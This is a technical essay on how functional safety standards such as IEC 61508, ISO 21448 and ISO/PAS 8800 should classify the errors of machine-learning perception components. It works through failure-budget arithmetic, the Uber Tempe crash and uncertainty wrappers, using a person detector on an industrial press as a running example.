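Their argument about those rules starts from curve fitting. An engineer who fits a straight line to twenty measurements chooses the slope and intercept that bring the line closest to the points. Twenty new measurements of the same process would give a slightly different line. Training a neural network is the same kind of procedure with far more parameters. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the fitted parameters and the decisions made with them are random, and that the system therefore has a failure probability. They think a model can meet the requirement for predictable behaviour in functional safety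 standards if engineers can predict its behaviour statistically. They call this a key difference from ordinary software, which engineers regard as deterministic. In the abstract of a talk on the same work, Braband writes of the "random failure behavior of the ML system".

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the white paper of a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, also call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". They distinguish three errors that learning introduces:

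- The approximation error arises when no function of the chosen type matches the truth, as when an engineer fits a straight line to a curve.
- The estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample.
- The optimization error arises when the training program stops at a solution that is not the best one for that sample.

Only the estimation error shrinks reliably as the sample grows. It is also the error that Braband and Schäbe's calculation covers.

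### A classifier with one measurement

Their example is a classifier that takes one measurement X of an object and decides whether the object belongs to a group called "left" or a group called "right". In each group X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread σ. The classifier answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. The probability of calling a left object "right" is

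α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

and the probability of the opposite mistake is

β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R).

Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 is at most x. (The printed formulas lack the brackets around z − m.)

If the two groups have means of 0 and 6 and each has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3 lies three standard deviations from either mean. Both error probabilities are then 1 − Φ(3) = 0.00135, or about one object in 740.

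In practice engineers don't know the means and spreads and have to estimate them. Suppose a team measures ten objects of each kind and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. The threshold will typically miss the ideal value of 3 by about 0.22. One team might end up at 2.55 and misclassify 0.54 percent of left objects as right, while an equally careful team might end up at 3.45 and misclassify only 0.03 percent. If misclassifying left objects is the dangerous mistake, the first team's classifier is about 19 times as dangerous as the second's.

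Braband and Schäbe guard against bad luck of this kind by replacing each estimate with a pessimistic confidence bound. For left objects they need a mean that is closer to the threshold than the estimate, and a larger spread:

m_L (bound) = m_L (estimate) + t · σ_L (estimate) / √n

σ_L (bound) = σ_L (estimate) · √((n − 1) / χ²)

Here n is the sample size, and t and χ² come from standard statistical tables for a chosen probability γ that a bound is too optimistic. (The paper's formulas label the bounds on the means the other way round, but the pessimistic direction matches its text.) Because α depends on two bounds, Braband and Schäbe add 2γ to it. The table below applies their method with γ = 0.0125 and the threshold fixed at 3. It assumes that the sample gives exactly the right estimates, 0 and 1, so the rows differ only in how much the engineers can claim.

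| Objects measured in each group | Bound on the left mean | Bound on the left spread | α | α + 2γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread known | 0 | 1 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.0027 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 0.0098 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2.01 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With ten objects, the team can claim an error probability no lower than 17 percent, although the classifier's true error probability is about one in 740. More data help, but with this γ the total never falls below 0.025. A smaller γ lowers that minimum but widens the bounds.

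### Dividing the permitted failure rate

For a SIL 1 function with rare demands, the PFD must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe suggest giving 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the model, and splitting the model's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. According to the table, a sample of 100 objects per group is enough, but ten is too few.

They leave SIL 4, with its limit of 0.0001, as an exercise for the reader. In the same proportions, the model gets 5 × 10⁻⁵, with α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. With known means and spreads, a threshold of about 4.06 would meet the target. With 100 objects in each group, the wider bounds push the threshold to about 6.1, which is beyond the average right object. The classifier would then label more than half of the right objects "left", making it too inaccurate to sell.

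The person detector needs a PFH, so the calculation must include how often demands arise. If L is the permitted PFH, H the hardware's share and D the number of demands per hour, the probability p of a dangerous error per demand has to satisfy

p ≤ (L − H) / D.

At SIL 2, L is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The detector's hardware uses 6 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the model. Workers enter the zone ten times an hour, so the model may miss at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ of these entries, or one in 25 million. The assumed miss rate of one in 10,000 is 2,500 times that limit. If the hardware never failed, the limit would rise only to one in 10 million. For models like this one, how the allowance is divided between hardware and model hardly matters, because the model's errors alone exceed all of it.

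Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, use a similar formula, P > 1 − L/D, where P is the probability that the output stays within a safe range. They took it from IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for safety-related sensors, reasoning that a learned component, like a sensor, varies with its surroundings. For SIL 3 they require P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which matches a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and four demands an hour. Their formula allocates all of L to the component, while Braband and Schäbe would first deduct the hardware's share. Morikawa and Matsubara also believe that current functional safety standards disallow or strongly prohibit safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour, and an assessor who agrees would reject the calculation whatever its result.

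### Putzer's λ_AI

Henrik Putzer, a German safety engineer, has proposed λ_AI, an AI counterpart to the hardware failure rate λ. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes a development process that treats AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. A development team starts from the requirements for an AI component and a grade for how well it has to perform, follows a template for that type of AI, and delivers the component with a "confidence level" λ_AI. Putzer and Wozniak say λ_AI is conceptually similar to the hardware λ in ISO 26262 but needs a different method of calculation. They leave both its definition and the method to later papers.

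Braband and Schäbe objected in 2020, and again in 2022, that Putzer gave no concise definition of λ_AI. Without one, nobody can tell whether a λ_AI of 10⁻⁷ means one dangerous error in ten million hours, one in ten million decisions, or a degree of confidence in the developers' work. A rate per hour could go into the budget directly, a rate per decision would first have to be multiplied by the number of decisions per hour, and a degree of confidence could not go in at all.

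Putzer does not class the errors as random hardware failures either. In an interview on the website of fortiss, the Bavarian research institute where Wozniak works, he described a third type of malfunction, in addition to random and systematic ones, that comes from uncertainty. He still wants new methods for determining its failure rate. In the same interview, his colleague Harald Rueß said that image systems have a recognition rate of perhaps 95 to 98 percent, while a safety-critical traffic-sign reader needs well over 99.9999 percent.

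### Railway versions since 2020

Railway engineers already work with a tolerable hazard rate for each function, so they have good reason to want a number for machine-learning errors. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*, restated their view for this audience and limited it to frozen models. They divide the safety case into two parts. The first covers the hardware and software that run the model. They expect the software to meet its SIL easily, because a network is a fairly simple formula to program. The second covers the model's decisions, which it makes "with certain probabilities".

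A calculation for driverless freight trains shows what the arithmetic looks like on a real design problem. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, allow 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. They assume that a camera channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. Their basic module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and it reports a clear track only if neither sees anything. Both miss with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. At two demands a day, this gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour (they print 6 × 10⁻⁵), which is over a thousand times the limit. With three such modules, all of which must report a clear track before the train continues, the result is

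(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well inside the limit, provided that the channels miss obstacles independently of one another.

Gleirscher and colleagues thus put a network's error probability into a hazard rate, as Braband and Schäbe recommend, but they call the errors systematic. They say the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they cannot certify their design under the railway standards alone and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Calling the errors random would not have been enough, because an assessor would still have to accept a misread image as a hardware fault.

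Railway manufacturers don't seem to have adopted the budget approach. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom note that the typical target for models is 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which falls short of the tolerable hazard rates. They compare a share of decisions with a rate per hour without accounting for the number of demands, but their conclusion still holds when demands are included. If an obstacle appeared twice a day, a 99 percent accurate detector would miss one about every 1,200 hours, about 80 times as often as the upper limit of SIL 1 allows. They report that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, and they look for progress in robustness, explanations of the model's output and clearly defined operating conditions. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025), a research project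 on driverless regional trains, list the lack of a railway safety standard for AI-based perception among the barriers.

### What varies and what stays fixed

A critic who regards machine-learning errors as systematic can accept most of this arithmetic and still reject the word "random". In the left/right example, chance affects which sample the engineers collect. After that, the unlucky team's threshold stays at 2.55 in every unit, and only the objects encountered in service vary. Braband and Schäbe wrote in 2022 that the AI itself is not deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with their restriction to frozen models.

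Supporters of this view reply that a budget needs only an expected frequency. IEC 61508 expresses its targets as averages, and a PFH contains no information about the cause of a failure. If 0.54 percent of left objects measure more than 2.55 and the objects arrive in no particular order, the unlucky team's classifier will make a dangerous error on 0.54 percent of left objects. The randomness comes from the arriving objects, so the classifier itself can be fixed.

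This reply is convincing for incoming scenes, as long as the mix of scenes in use stays close to the one the engineers sampled. It is weaker for the chance involved in training. The probability of the dangerous error is about 0.0017 when averaged over all the teams that might have measured ten objects of each kind. Such an average is useful for memory chips, which differ from press to press, but all 1,000 presses in a fleet run the same trained model. If the developers had bad luck, the rate is 0.0054 on every press, with no better models in the fleet to offset it.

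Braband and Schäbe's confidence bounds partly address this difficulty, since they apply to the classifier that the team actually has. However, the sum α + 2γ adds a share of demands, α, to the chance that the sample was misleading, γ. If the sample was misleading, every unit may err more often than claimed for as long as it is in service. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that γ can be read as the probability that the true value lies outside the bound only under a Bayesian interpretation, which starts from an assumption about the likely values, made before seeing the data. This assumption matters because the γ terms take up half of the model's share in their SIL 1 example.

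IEC 61508 also defines a random hardware failure as one that results from a degradation mechanism, and no such mechanism is involved in missing the crouching worker. A standards committee that wanted to count such misses in the same budget would have to change either the definition or the budget's scope.

### Conditions on the model and the data

Braband and Schäbe attach demanding conditions to their proposal. They illustrate these conditions with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual statistics and the fitted line agree for all four to at least two decimal places, so engineers who looked only at the calculated figures would notice no difference. But only one set is a plausible scatter around a straight line. In another the points form a curve, in the third one outlier tilts the line, and in the fourth a single remote point determines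 it completely.

The first condition they draw from this is that the form of the model must be right. In the left/right example they assume normal distributions, which they say engineers would have to justify in a real application. Suppose the assumption is wrong because one left object in 100 belongs to a subgroup with a mean of 3, much like crouching workers among people. The classifier gets half of that subgroup wrong, and its overall error probability rises from 0.00135 to about 0.0063. A sample of 100 left objects has a 37 percent chance of containing none from the subgroup, and then the engineers could not detect the problem from the calculation.

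For neural networks, Braband and Schäbe rely on George Cybenko's 1989 theorem that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They therefore suggest networks with a single large hidden layer for dependable applications. Developers would still have to show that a continuous function can separate the classes, which depends on the application. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so training may fail to find them.

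The training data must also be representative, and every copy of the system must operate in surroundings similar to those of its training, with restrictions on its use if necessary. The developers need a way to detect outliers and must justify the cost function, or training objective. The model must either classify all the training data correctly or come with a good calculation of its error probability. Counting mistakes is not enough, because one misclassified example near the boundary can represent a whole region of similar cases, and some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

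Braband and Schäbe admit that their example is academic. They challenge other researchers to take a set of two-dimensional points, sorted into two classes by an unknown process, and produce a safety argument for a classifier under a recognized standard such as IEC 61508. They write that if nobody can do this under assumptions that engineers can check, at least some classes of AI algorithms cannot be used for safety functions. They also considered relying on long failure-free operation, but judged the necessary hours too hard to accumulate.

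They see two options for developers who cannot meet the conditions. The AI can do work that has no dangerous consequences and so needs no SIL, or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL can check its decisions and block the dangerous ones. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, a 2025 study by the software company CLEARSY, takes the second option. It describes work for the International Union of Railways in which a model judges from images whether the track is free, and a separate controller checks the model's proposal against rules on track gauge, curvature and whether the rails run parallel. Safety depends only on the controller, so the model needs no share of the failure budget.

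## The view that machine-learning errors are a third kind, performance insufficiency

Braband and Schäbe group a model's errors with the failures of worn hardware. The car industry instead wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It puts the technical limits of a working system in their own class, performance insufficiency, and some engineers place machine-learning errors there. On this view, the detector misses the crouching worker because it has reached the limit of what it can do, not because of a worn part or an ordinary design mistake.

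### Hazards without a malfunction

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a steel plate covering roadworks. The radar works as its supplier promised and the software meets every requirement, but the plate returns an echo like that of a stationary car. The car brakes hard on an open road, and the driver behind runs into it. An auditor who checked the car against ISO 26262 might find nothing to correct, because that standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that engineers usually take a malfunction to mean a random hardware fault or a systematic error in the system, hardware or software.

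ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from technological shortcomings and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the lane-keeping aid seems to manage alone. ISO published the first version in 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary form of standard. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019), that version dealt with shortcomings and misuse in driver-assistance systems, which a human driver still supervises. The full standard followed in 2022 and extended to higher levels of automation.

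ISO 21448 calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies and divides them into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the system's technical capability. Either type leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition occurs, which is a circumstance in the scene such as the steel plate in the radar example.

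*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a case in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, which is a functional insufficiency. It results from an insufficiency of specification, because the developers never described hidden areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The proposed remedy is to add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to people who may be there. If the car uses machine learning, the training data would also have to contain labelled hidden areas.

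The failure to detect the crouching worker could be classified in two ways, depending partly on what the detector's developers specified, even though the image, the score of 0.12 and the injury would be the same. If they specified only standing and walking people, the miss results from an insufficiency of specification. If they specified every posture and trained the model on plenty of crouching people, but it still cannot distinguish him from the pallet, the miss results from a performance insufficiency.

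### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the person detector, the four groups might contain these cases:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A worker walks upright through the zone in daylight, and the press stops | A worker crouches beside a pallet, and the press keeps running |
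| **Unknown** | A worker enters with an open umbrella, which nobody has tested, and the press would stop | A worker enters behind a sheet of reflective foil, which nobody has considered, and the press would keep running |

Developers can work on a known hazardous scenario directly, by retraining the model, adding a sensor or forbidding the use of pallets near the press. They then test whether the scenario is still hazardous. If it isn't, they reclassify it as known and not hazardous.

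Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by systematically varying light, posture and background, recording long periods of ordinary work, and watching the product after its release. Some of this search can start from existing lists. Radlak and colleagues cite researchers who identified 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision, and argue that test data should cover them. No search can show that no such scenarios remain, so the standard calls for developers to argue that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low.

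This argument requires a quantitative target. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that the developers regard as reasonable, for example a lower risk than human drivers cause on similar roads. A validation target is a value that testers can check to support the claim that the system meets the criterion. Burton notes that one criterion may require several targets.

Engineers can calculate how often a hazardous behaviour may occur from how often it may cause harm. Suppose the acceptance criterion for unnecessary emergency braking is at most one injury in 100 million kilometres. If another car is following closely in one in ten cases, its driver fails to stop in one in 20 of those, and one in five of the resulting crashes injures someone, then one unnecessary braking in 1,000 leads to an injury. The car may therefore brake unnecessarily at most once in 100,000 kilometres. The validation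 target would state how far test cars must drive, and how many times they may brake unnecessarily, before the developers can claim this rate.

The standard has no counterpart to the SIL table, which sets fixed bands of permitted failure rates. Developers choose their own criterion for acceptable risk and have to defend it. Assessors may therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as whether the evidence is good enough.

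### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself under the supervision of an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had made of the woman in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What followed |
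|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car kept its speed of about 44 miles per hour |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated her as newly detected |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | The software started her track afresh at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The car kept its course |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around her |
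| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software recognized an emergency but held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car began to slow and sounded an alarm |

At 44 miles per hour a car covers nearly 20 metres a second, so the sensors detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped within about 28 metres. Even if it had started braking at that rate only 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour instead of 39, assuming the brakes responded at once.

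The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crosswalk. This is an insufficiency of specification and does not depend on machine learning, since a hand-written program based on the same assumption would have the same gap. The shifting classification, by contrast, is an example of a performance insufficiency. The recognition software ran on working hardware but could not consistently classify a person pushing a bicycle. The triggering condition was that she crossed a dark road with a bicycle at a place where the design did not account for pedestrians.

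Two further causes were ordinary design decisions. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If it had kept them, it could have detected an object moving steadily toward the car's lane, whatever the object was. Uber's engineers also deliberately added the one-second delay, because the car often detected emergencies that were not there. They relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's assessment of safety risks.

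The delay shows how the classes overlap. Engineers deliberately built it into conventional software, but they did so to cope with the recognition system's false alarms, which are a performance insufficiency. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. He reports the board's finding that Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the preceding year and a half. Uber could therefore have searched those incidents for hazardous scenarios before the fatal crash.

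Calling the whole accident a performance insufficiency would hide three causes that reviewers could have found by reading the design: the assumption about crosswalks, the discarded history and the delayed braking. But a review that only compared the program with its requirements could also have missed the crosswalk assumption, because the requirements didn't mention people who cross outside crosswalks. The analyst has to ask who might cross the road, and ISO 21448's search for triggering conditions prompts that question.

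### Burton's causal model

Burton, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, adapted the ideas of ISO 21448 to trained models. In his account, causes such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable architecture leave the model with insufficiencies, such as poor performance on unfamiliar images. The model produces an error when a triggering condition in the input exposes an insufficiency. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing fails to compensate for it. Burton leaves faults in the computer and in the program that runs the model to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

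He states the safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that satisfies a set of assumptions A, the output of the system M has to satisfy a set of guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

For the person detector, A might require at least 200 lux of light and a clean lens, and G might require that the detector find each person within ten successive images, or half a second. Nobody can prove the contract for every possible image, so Burton turns it into a probability. If P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in use, the system is acceptably safe when

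Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy both A and G / Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion. In practice the developers do not know P(i). They count the share of test inputs on which the guarantee fails, λ, and require 1 − λ to exceed AC. Burton's λ is a probability per input, unlike the hardware λ, which is a rate per hour.

Counting inputs in this way is reliable only if the test inputs resemble those in use. Suppose 98 percent of the people who enter the zone are standing and the detector misses one in 50,000 of them, while it misses one in 250 of the 2 percent who crouch. Its miss rate in the factory is about one in 10,000. If half the people in the test set are crouching, the measured rate is about one in 500, which is 20 times too high. If none are crouching, the measured rate is one in 50,000, which is five times too low.

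Burton therefore supplements the measured rate with tests of particular properties of the model, such as how its errors cluster and how it reacts to small changes in the image. Clustering matters because a filter over successive images can remove a single miss but not a long run of them. If misses were independent and occurred in one image in 100, ten in a row would almost never happen, but the detector misses the crouching worker in every image until he gets up.

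Measures that work during operation provide another kind of evidence. A second sensor might detect people whom the camera missed, and the developers must then show what proportion of the remaining errors it catches, which Burton calls diagnostic coverage. If the evidence still isn't convincing, they change the training data, the model or the permitted conditions of use and repeat the cycle. Burton's method aims to minimize the "leap of faith" from test results to performance in service, but he admits that some of it remains. He also concludes that a safety case for machine learning, unlike one for conventional software, will need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate.

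Like Braband and Schäbe, Burton wants a probability for the model's errors, but he compares it with an acceptance criterion instead of deducting it from the allowance for hardware. He also asks for a causal explanation, which their calculation doesn't provide.

Burton and Herd develop this part further in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). According to Nolte and colleagues, Burton and Herd's scheme requires developers to argue separately that they have described the task and its surroundings well enough, that the data cover this description, and that the model performs well enough on it. A model with excellent results on its data can still be unsafe if the description leaves out hidden pedestrians.

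### ISO/PAS 8800 and the German rules on autonomous systems

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the idea to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It defines an AI model as a construct that makes inferences or predictions from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition covers all trained models and some older systems that reason from stored facts, but not programs that only apply fixed rules.

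Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to analyse the vehicle's hazards and set requirements for it before they start the AI safety lifecycle, which includes monitoring the model in service. Nolte and colleagues propose that developers first analyse hazards in terms of behaviour, for example driving too fast past parked cars, without assuming a cause. They can then consider electrical and electronic failures under ISO 26262, insufficiencies of specification and of the sensors under ISO 21448, and performance insufficiencies of the AI under ISO/PAS 8800. One safety goal, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians, applies to all these causes. However, Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 offers no specific method for deriving the AI's requirements from the vehicle's.

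They also doubt that AI is the main source of the difficulty. They argue that much of it comes from an open environment whose situations developers cannot fully foresee, and that a conventional program on a public road faces the same problem. The radar that brakes for a steel plate, for example, needs no trained model. Performance insufficiency is therefore broader than machine-learning error. Conversely, some bad outputs of trained models have ordinary causes. If a worker labeling the training photographs ignored the written instructions, or a programmer mixed up two folders of images, reviewers can compare what happened with what should have happened, as they would for any other development mistake.

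The German series VDE-AR-E 2842-61 covers more than cars. VDE, an association for electrical engineering, published the general part in 2021. According to VDE's *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021), the series sets out a reference lifecycle by analogy with IEC 61508. The lifecycle is Putzer and Wozniak's and includes AI as a third technology. In an announcement, VDE says the series is almost 600 pages long and recommends it as a basis for further standards under the EU's AI Act.

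It is unclear whether the series has a third kind of failure as well as a third technology. In his fortiss interview, Putzer spoke of a type of malfunction that comes from uncertainty, but Putzer and Wozniak name no such class in their account of the lifecycle. They mention uncertainty only as something that analysts need to combine with other attributes when they assess risks. A guide to the series from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, includes the uncertain output of data-driven models among the problems that the series addresses, but it names no separate class of failure either. Putzer and Rasmus Adler of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) contributed to the guide. Radlak and colleagues add that the part on management sets neither target failure rates nor acceptable levels of remaining risk, so developers have to find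 these elsewhere.

### Putting a number on uncertainty

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE developed the uncertainty wrapper, which could supply one such figure. A wrapper is a program around a trained model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. Adler's *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* gives an example in which the model answers 1 and the wrapper adds an uncertainty of 32 percent at a confidence of 0.95. The 32 percent is an upper bound on the probability of error, and the confidence limits the chance that this bound is too low.

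The estimate accounts for three sources of error. The model can be wrong even with good images, the input may be poor, for instance because of rain, and the system may be in surroundings it wasn't intended for. In Adler's example, the wrapper uses a rain sensor to judge the quality of the input and a satellite position to check whether the vehicle is inside its intended area. Neither signal has to pass through the model, so the wrapper doesn't depend on how sure the model seems.

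To build a wrapper for the person detector, developers would run the finished model on labelled images that they had kept out of training. They would group the images by conditions that sensors can recognize, such as light and dust, and calculate an upper bound on the miss rate in each group. With invented counts, the result might be:

| Conditions | Images with a person | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
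|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean lens | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Dim, dusty lens | 200 | 8 | 4% | about 7% |

The 0.13 percent reflects the model's own limits, since the images in this group are good. The increase to 7 percent in dim light comes from input quality. If the wrapper also estimates a 2 percent chance that the present scene lies outside the tested surroundings, and counts every such output as wrong, the combined bound is 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or about 9 percent. The control system can act on this bound, for example by stopping the press whenever it exceeds 1 percent, though this would cause more stoppages on dark afternoons.

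A wrapper's bound applies to a group of images as a whole, so it can hide a failure that affects only some of them. If the developers group images by light and dust but not by posture, the wrapper assigns the crouching worker in bright light a bound of 0.13 percent, although the model misses him every time. Even for the group as a whole, where the bound is correct, it is about 30,000 times the 4 × 10⁻⁸ per entry that the detector's SIL 2 budget allows. This wrapper can therefore flag bad conditions but falls far short of a safety case.

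Estimating whether a scene is out of scope is even harder, because developers have few examples of such scenes. Fraunhofer IESE has tried statistical measures of how far the inputs in use are from the expected ones, for traffic signs and person detection. This distance shows that the inputs have changed, but it is at best an indirect sign of how many more errors the model will make.

DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification published in January 2024, defines common terminology, classifies the sources of uncertainty and sets requirements for measuring it. According to Fraunhofer IESE, which helped to write the document, it uses wrappers as an example of how developers can meet the requirements.

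### Whether the category is only a new label

Engineers who regard machine-learning errors as systematic can object that a third kind is unnecessary. IEC 61508 already counts a forgotten requirement as a cause of systematic failure, so that category includes insufficiencies of specification. Performance insufficiencies also belong there, because they are properties of the design. Even ISO 26262 can cover them, since it defines malfunctions relative to the intent of the design, and the makers of the person detector intended it to find crouching workers.

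Supporters of the separate class answer that a specification can be mistaken only if somebody could have written a correct one, and nobody can write one for "find every person". Radlak and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian" and that examples have to supply the rest. Burton considers a full list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Putzer and Wozniak note that the requirements for a neural network are implicit in its training data, so developers can't trace each one to a piece of the design as they do in conventional software.

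Ladkin calls a domain vague to the extent that questions about it have no definite answer in the real world. One such question is whether an arm reaching into the zone from behind a pillar counts as a person in the zone. He argues that a model of a vague domain can still be accurate, but that people have to establish this by experience and by comparison with expert judgement, not just by checking the model against a text.

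This reply is right that conformity to a specification cannot be the whole test when the specification is incomplete. It is less convincing as an argument that machine-learning errors are a third kind of failure, because the definition of systematic failure does not mention conformity, and a trained model's blind spot still has the deterministic cause that the definition requires.

If developers follow Burton and write a requirement with a bounded error rate, such as missing at most one person in 10,000, a single missed worker no longer violates it. Only a higher rate does, and no one can tell that from one accident. By contrast, one reproducible wrong result is enough to prove an ordinary bug. The third category therefore describes something real, a requirement that the product can meet while still making dangerous errors. But the category describes how engineers judge the product, and an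 error can belong to it and also be systematic.

### What changes for an assessor

The label has its largest effect on the questions that an assessor puts to the maker of the person detector. The three views lead to different files of evidence:

| | Systematic fault | Share of the failure budget | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure for the model | None | Probability of a dangerous error, within the SIL limit | Acceptance criterion that the maker has to justify |
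| Main evidence | Records of the prescribed development activities | Calculation from a representative sample | Triggering conditions, tests of each, and exposure to realistic use |
| A new kind of miss in service | Design fault that the maker has to correct | One event in the expected count | Newly known hazardous scenario, whose risk the maker has to evaluate |

An assessor of a performance insufficiency would ask who could enter the zone, in what posture and light, and behind which objects. The assessor could not learn this from records of a flawless development process or from a low average miss rate. If people crouch in 2 percent of entries but those entries account for most of the misses, as in the example above, the assessor could insist on a fence or a second sensor for that case even though the average miss rate met its target.

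The assessor also has to consider what happens after release. Nolte and colleagues regard field monitoring as a necessary consequence of an open environment. If reports show that the developers underestimated a risk, the manufacturer has to reconsider its decisions and update the product. In severe cases, a good safety culture allows it to ground the whole fleet. The SIL calculation for hardware has no comparable step, although a manufacturer would still recall a faulty relay.

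A company could misuse the label "performance insufficiency" by describing an ordinary mistake, such as discarding an object's history at every reclassification, as a limit of current technology and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor should first ask whether a competent reviewer could have found the cause with established methods. If so, the company should correct it even if the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion.

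ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to road vehicles, so the maker of the press's detector can borrow their methods but cannot claim conformity to them for a factory machine. An assessor working to IEC 61508 would still require sufficient systematic capability for every element, including the one with the trained model, and would have to treat the list of triggering conditions and the acceptance criterion as additions to that requirement.

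## The view that a systematic fault can still have a failure probability

The failure to detect the crouching worker can be systematic and still have a probability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, take this position, as do Peter Bishop and other researchers in software reliability. They use "systematic" to describe the cause of a failure and "probability" to describe how often it occurs. The fault stays the same, but nobody knows which input will come next, so failures in service form a random process. Ladkin (2017) writes in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* that researchers have developed this idea for over forty years and have used it successfully to assess the protection systems of British nuclear power plants.

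### From failing inputs to a probability

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a program whose output depends only on its input. They give each possible input the value 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. These values never change, and for Ladkin and Littlewood that is exactly what it means for software failures to be systematic. Chance enters only through the operational profile, which gives the probability P(d) that the next input will be d. The PFD is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails:

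PFD = Σ P(d), summed over every input d on which the system fails.

If a program fails on exactly three inputs, which make up 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 percent of demands, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.1 percent, or 10⁻³. The programmer's mistake in the person detector has a failure probability in the same sense. If one worker in 500 walks along the faulty strip, the strip adds 2 × 10⁻³ to the detector's PFD. Drawing from an urn of black and white balls is similar, since each ball's colour is fixed but the colour of the next ball drawn is uncertain.

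If each demand is independent of the ones before it and the probability p of failure stays constant, the successes and failures form a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of one coin. The probability that the first failure comes at demand number k is

(1 − p)^(k−1) · p,

and the average wait is 1/p demands. If the detector misses one worker in 10,000, it handles 10,000 entries into the zone on average up to and including its first miss. After 5,000 entries without a miss, the average wait is still 10,000, because neither the model nor the mix of people has changed. For systems that work continuously, Ladkin and Littlewood use the Poisson process, which has a constant failure rate per hour.

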